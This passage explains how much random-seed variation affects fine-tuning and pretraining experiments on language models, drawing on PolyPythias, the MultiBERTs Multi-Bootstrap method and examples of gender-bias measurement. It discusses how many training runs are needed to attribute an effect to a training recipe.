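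Other behaviour varied much less. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, although a measure so close to its maximum has little room to vary. Reasoning length isn't near a limit, and it still varied by only 20 words across the three models. The base model typically used about 1,000 words, so a researcher wouldn't need 11 runs to show that the fine-tuning shortened the reasoning.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports a similarly clear effect. The researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on text meant to strengthen its preference for one grammatical construction, and repeated the training with five seeds. The effect was between 0.66 and 0.84 every time, while the control stayed between −0.02 and 0.06. Two runs would probably have been enough to show the effect. The number of runs a developer needs depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation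 between runs, and only repeated training can measure that variation.

Researchers seldom repeat training with different random seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in fine-tuned models, attributes this to cost. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on two collections of language tasks and found none that was consistently best, so choosing a good seed and keeping it is no substitute for repeated runs. Using the same seed for both versions of a model doesn't help much either if their training data differ, because the seed then produces different batches.

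The best evidence on pretraining comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size used the same text and settings but differed in their initial weights and in how the text was divided into batches. Runs of the same size generally had similar average accuracy.

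Individual answers varied between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. If the answers were spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave different answers to 37.5% of the questions. So if a researcher lists the questions that two separately trained models answer differently and looks for the cause in their training data, many of those differences will not have come from the data.

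Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, both among the ten runs of the largest model. They were also the only runs whose training loss spiked. A developer with a single run may not know whether it is an outlier, though a spike in the loss is a useful warning.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Even with several runs, researchers need to combine variation between runs with variation between test items. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a method for this and tested it on 25 copies of BERT, an older language model. The copies differed in their initial weights and in the order of their training data.

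The method, called the Multi-Bootstrap, draws 25 runs at random from the 25 available, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the test items in the same way, then calculates the average score of the selected runs on the selected items. It repeats this many times, for example 1,000, and the spread of the results approximates the uncertainty from both runs and items. To test whether a change lowered a score, the researcher counts how often the recalculated difference is an increase.

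If each treated model started from one of the baseline models, the method draws the same runs for both versions, so random variation in pretraining that affects both models in a pair largely cancels out. If the two versions come from separate runs, the method draws their runs independently.

Sellam and colleagues used this to study gender bias in how models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their bias score was the correlation between a model's tendency to link an occupation with men or women and the actual share of each in that occupation. Among the 25 baseline models, the score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy was nearly constant. The Greek experiment had roughly the opposite pattern, with unstable accuracy and steadier behaviour, so developers can't assume that either accuracy or behaviour will always be more stable.

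The researchers then trained each baseline model further on text in which they had swapped gendered pronouns. They compared each resulting model with its own baseline and found that the bias score fell by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001). This pairing made the effect clear even though bias scores varied widely among the baseline models.

The researchers also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start and compared them with the models that had received it only at the end. The new models' bias score was 0.064 lower. The strength of the evidence depended on which sources of variation the researchers counted.

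| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

With only 60 occupations in the test, the full analysis doesn't show a clear benefit from starting early, although an analyst who resampled only the training runs would have reported one.

The Multi-Bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of runs. With three runs, it can draw only ten different combinations, and on average it estimates the variance between runs at two thirds of its true value. With one run, it can't estimate that variance.

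### What a single large run can show

One training run is enough to establish how a particular model behaves. If a developer tests a frontier model on the same items before and after its last stage of training, the error estimate for whether that model changed should reflect variation between items and attempts. That may be all the developer needs to know before releasing the model. Variation between training runs matters when the developer attributes the change to the training recipe and expects it to recur in the next model.

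Testing more checkpoints from the same run doesn't make up for having too few runs, because the checkpoints share a history. If an unlucky batch early in reinforcement learning pushed the model towards shortcuts, all the later checkpoints may show the effect. A steady trend across ten checkpoints from one run therefore counts as only one observation of the training recipe's effect.

A very large difference can be convincing even with few training runs. Even if the standard deviation between runs were 10 points, the 72.6-point gap that Tice and colleagues found between late training on good and on bad AI behaviour would be about five standard errors. Their most surprising result, the 8.0-point benefit of seeing bad behaviour throughout training, is less certain. If the standard deviation between runs were 3 points, that benefit would be only 1.9 standard errors, without counting the variation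 between test questions.

Both calculations use an assumed standard deviation. A developer can estimate the real one for the last stage by repeating that stage several times from the same checkpoint. For Olmo 3, post-training took about nine of the 56 days, so repeating part of it a few times would take less time than another pretraining run. This would measure the variation that arises within the stage, but not whether the stage has the same effect on a base model from a different pretraining run. The wide range of bias among the copies of BERT is a reason to expect that it sometimes won't.

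For pretraining, developers can only estimate the variation between runs from smaller models. The largest models in PolyPythias have 410 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and its two outlier runs were both at that size.
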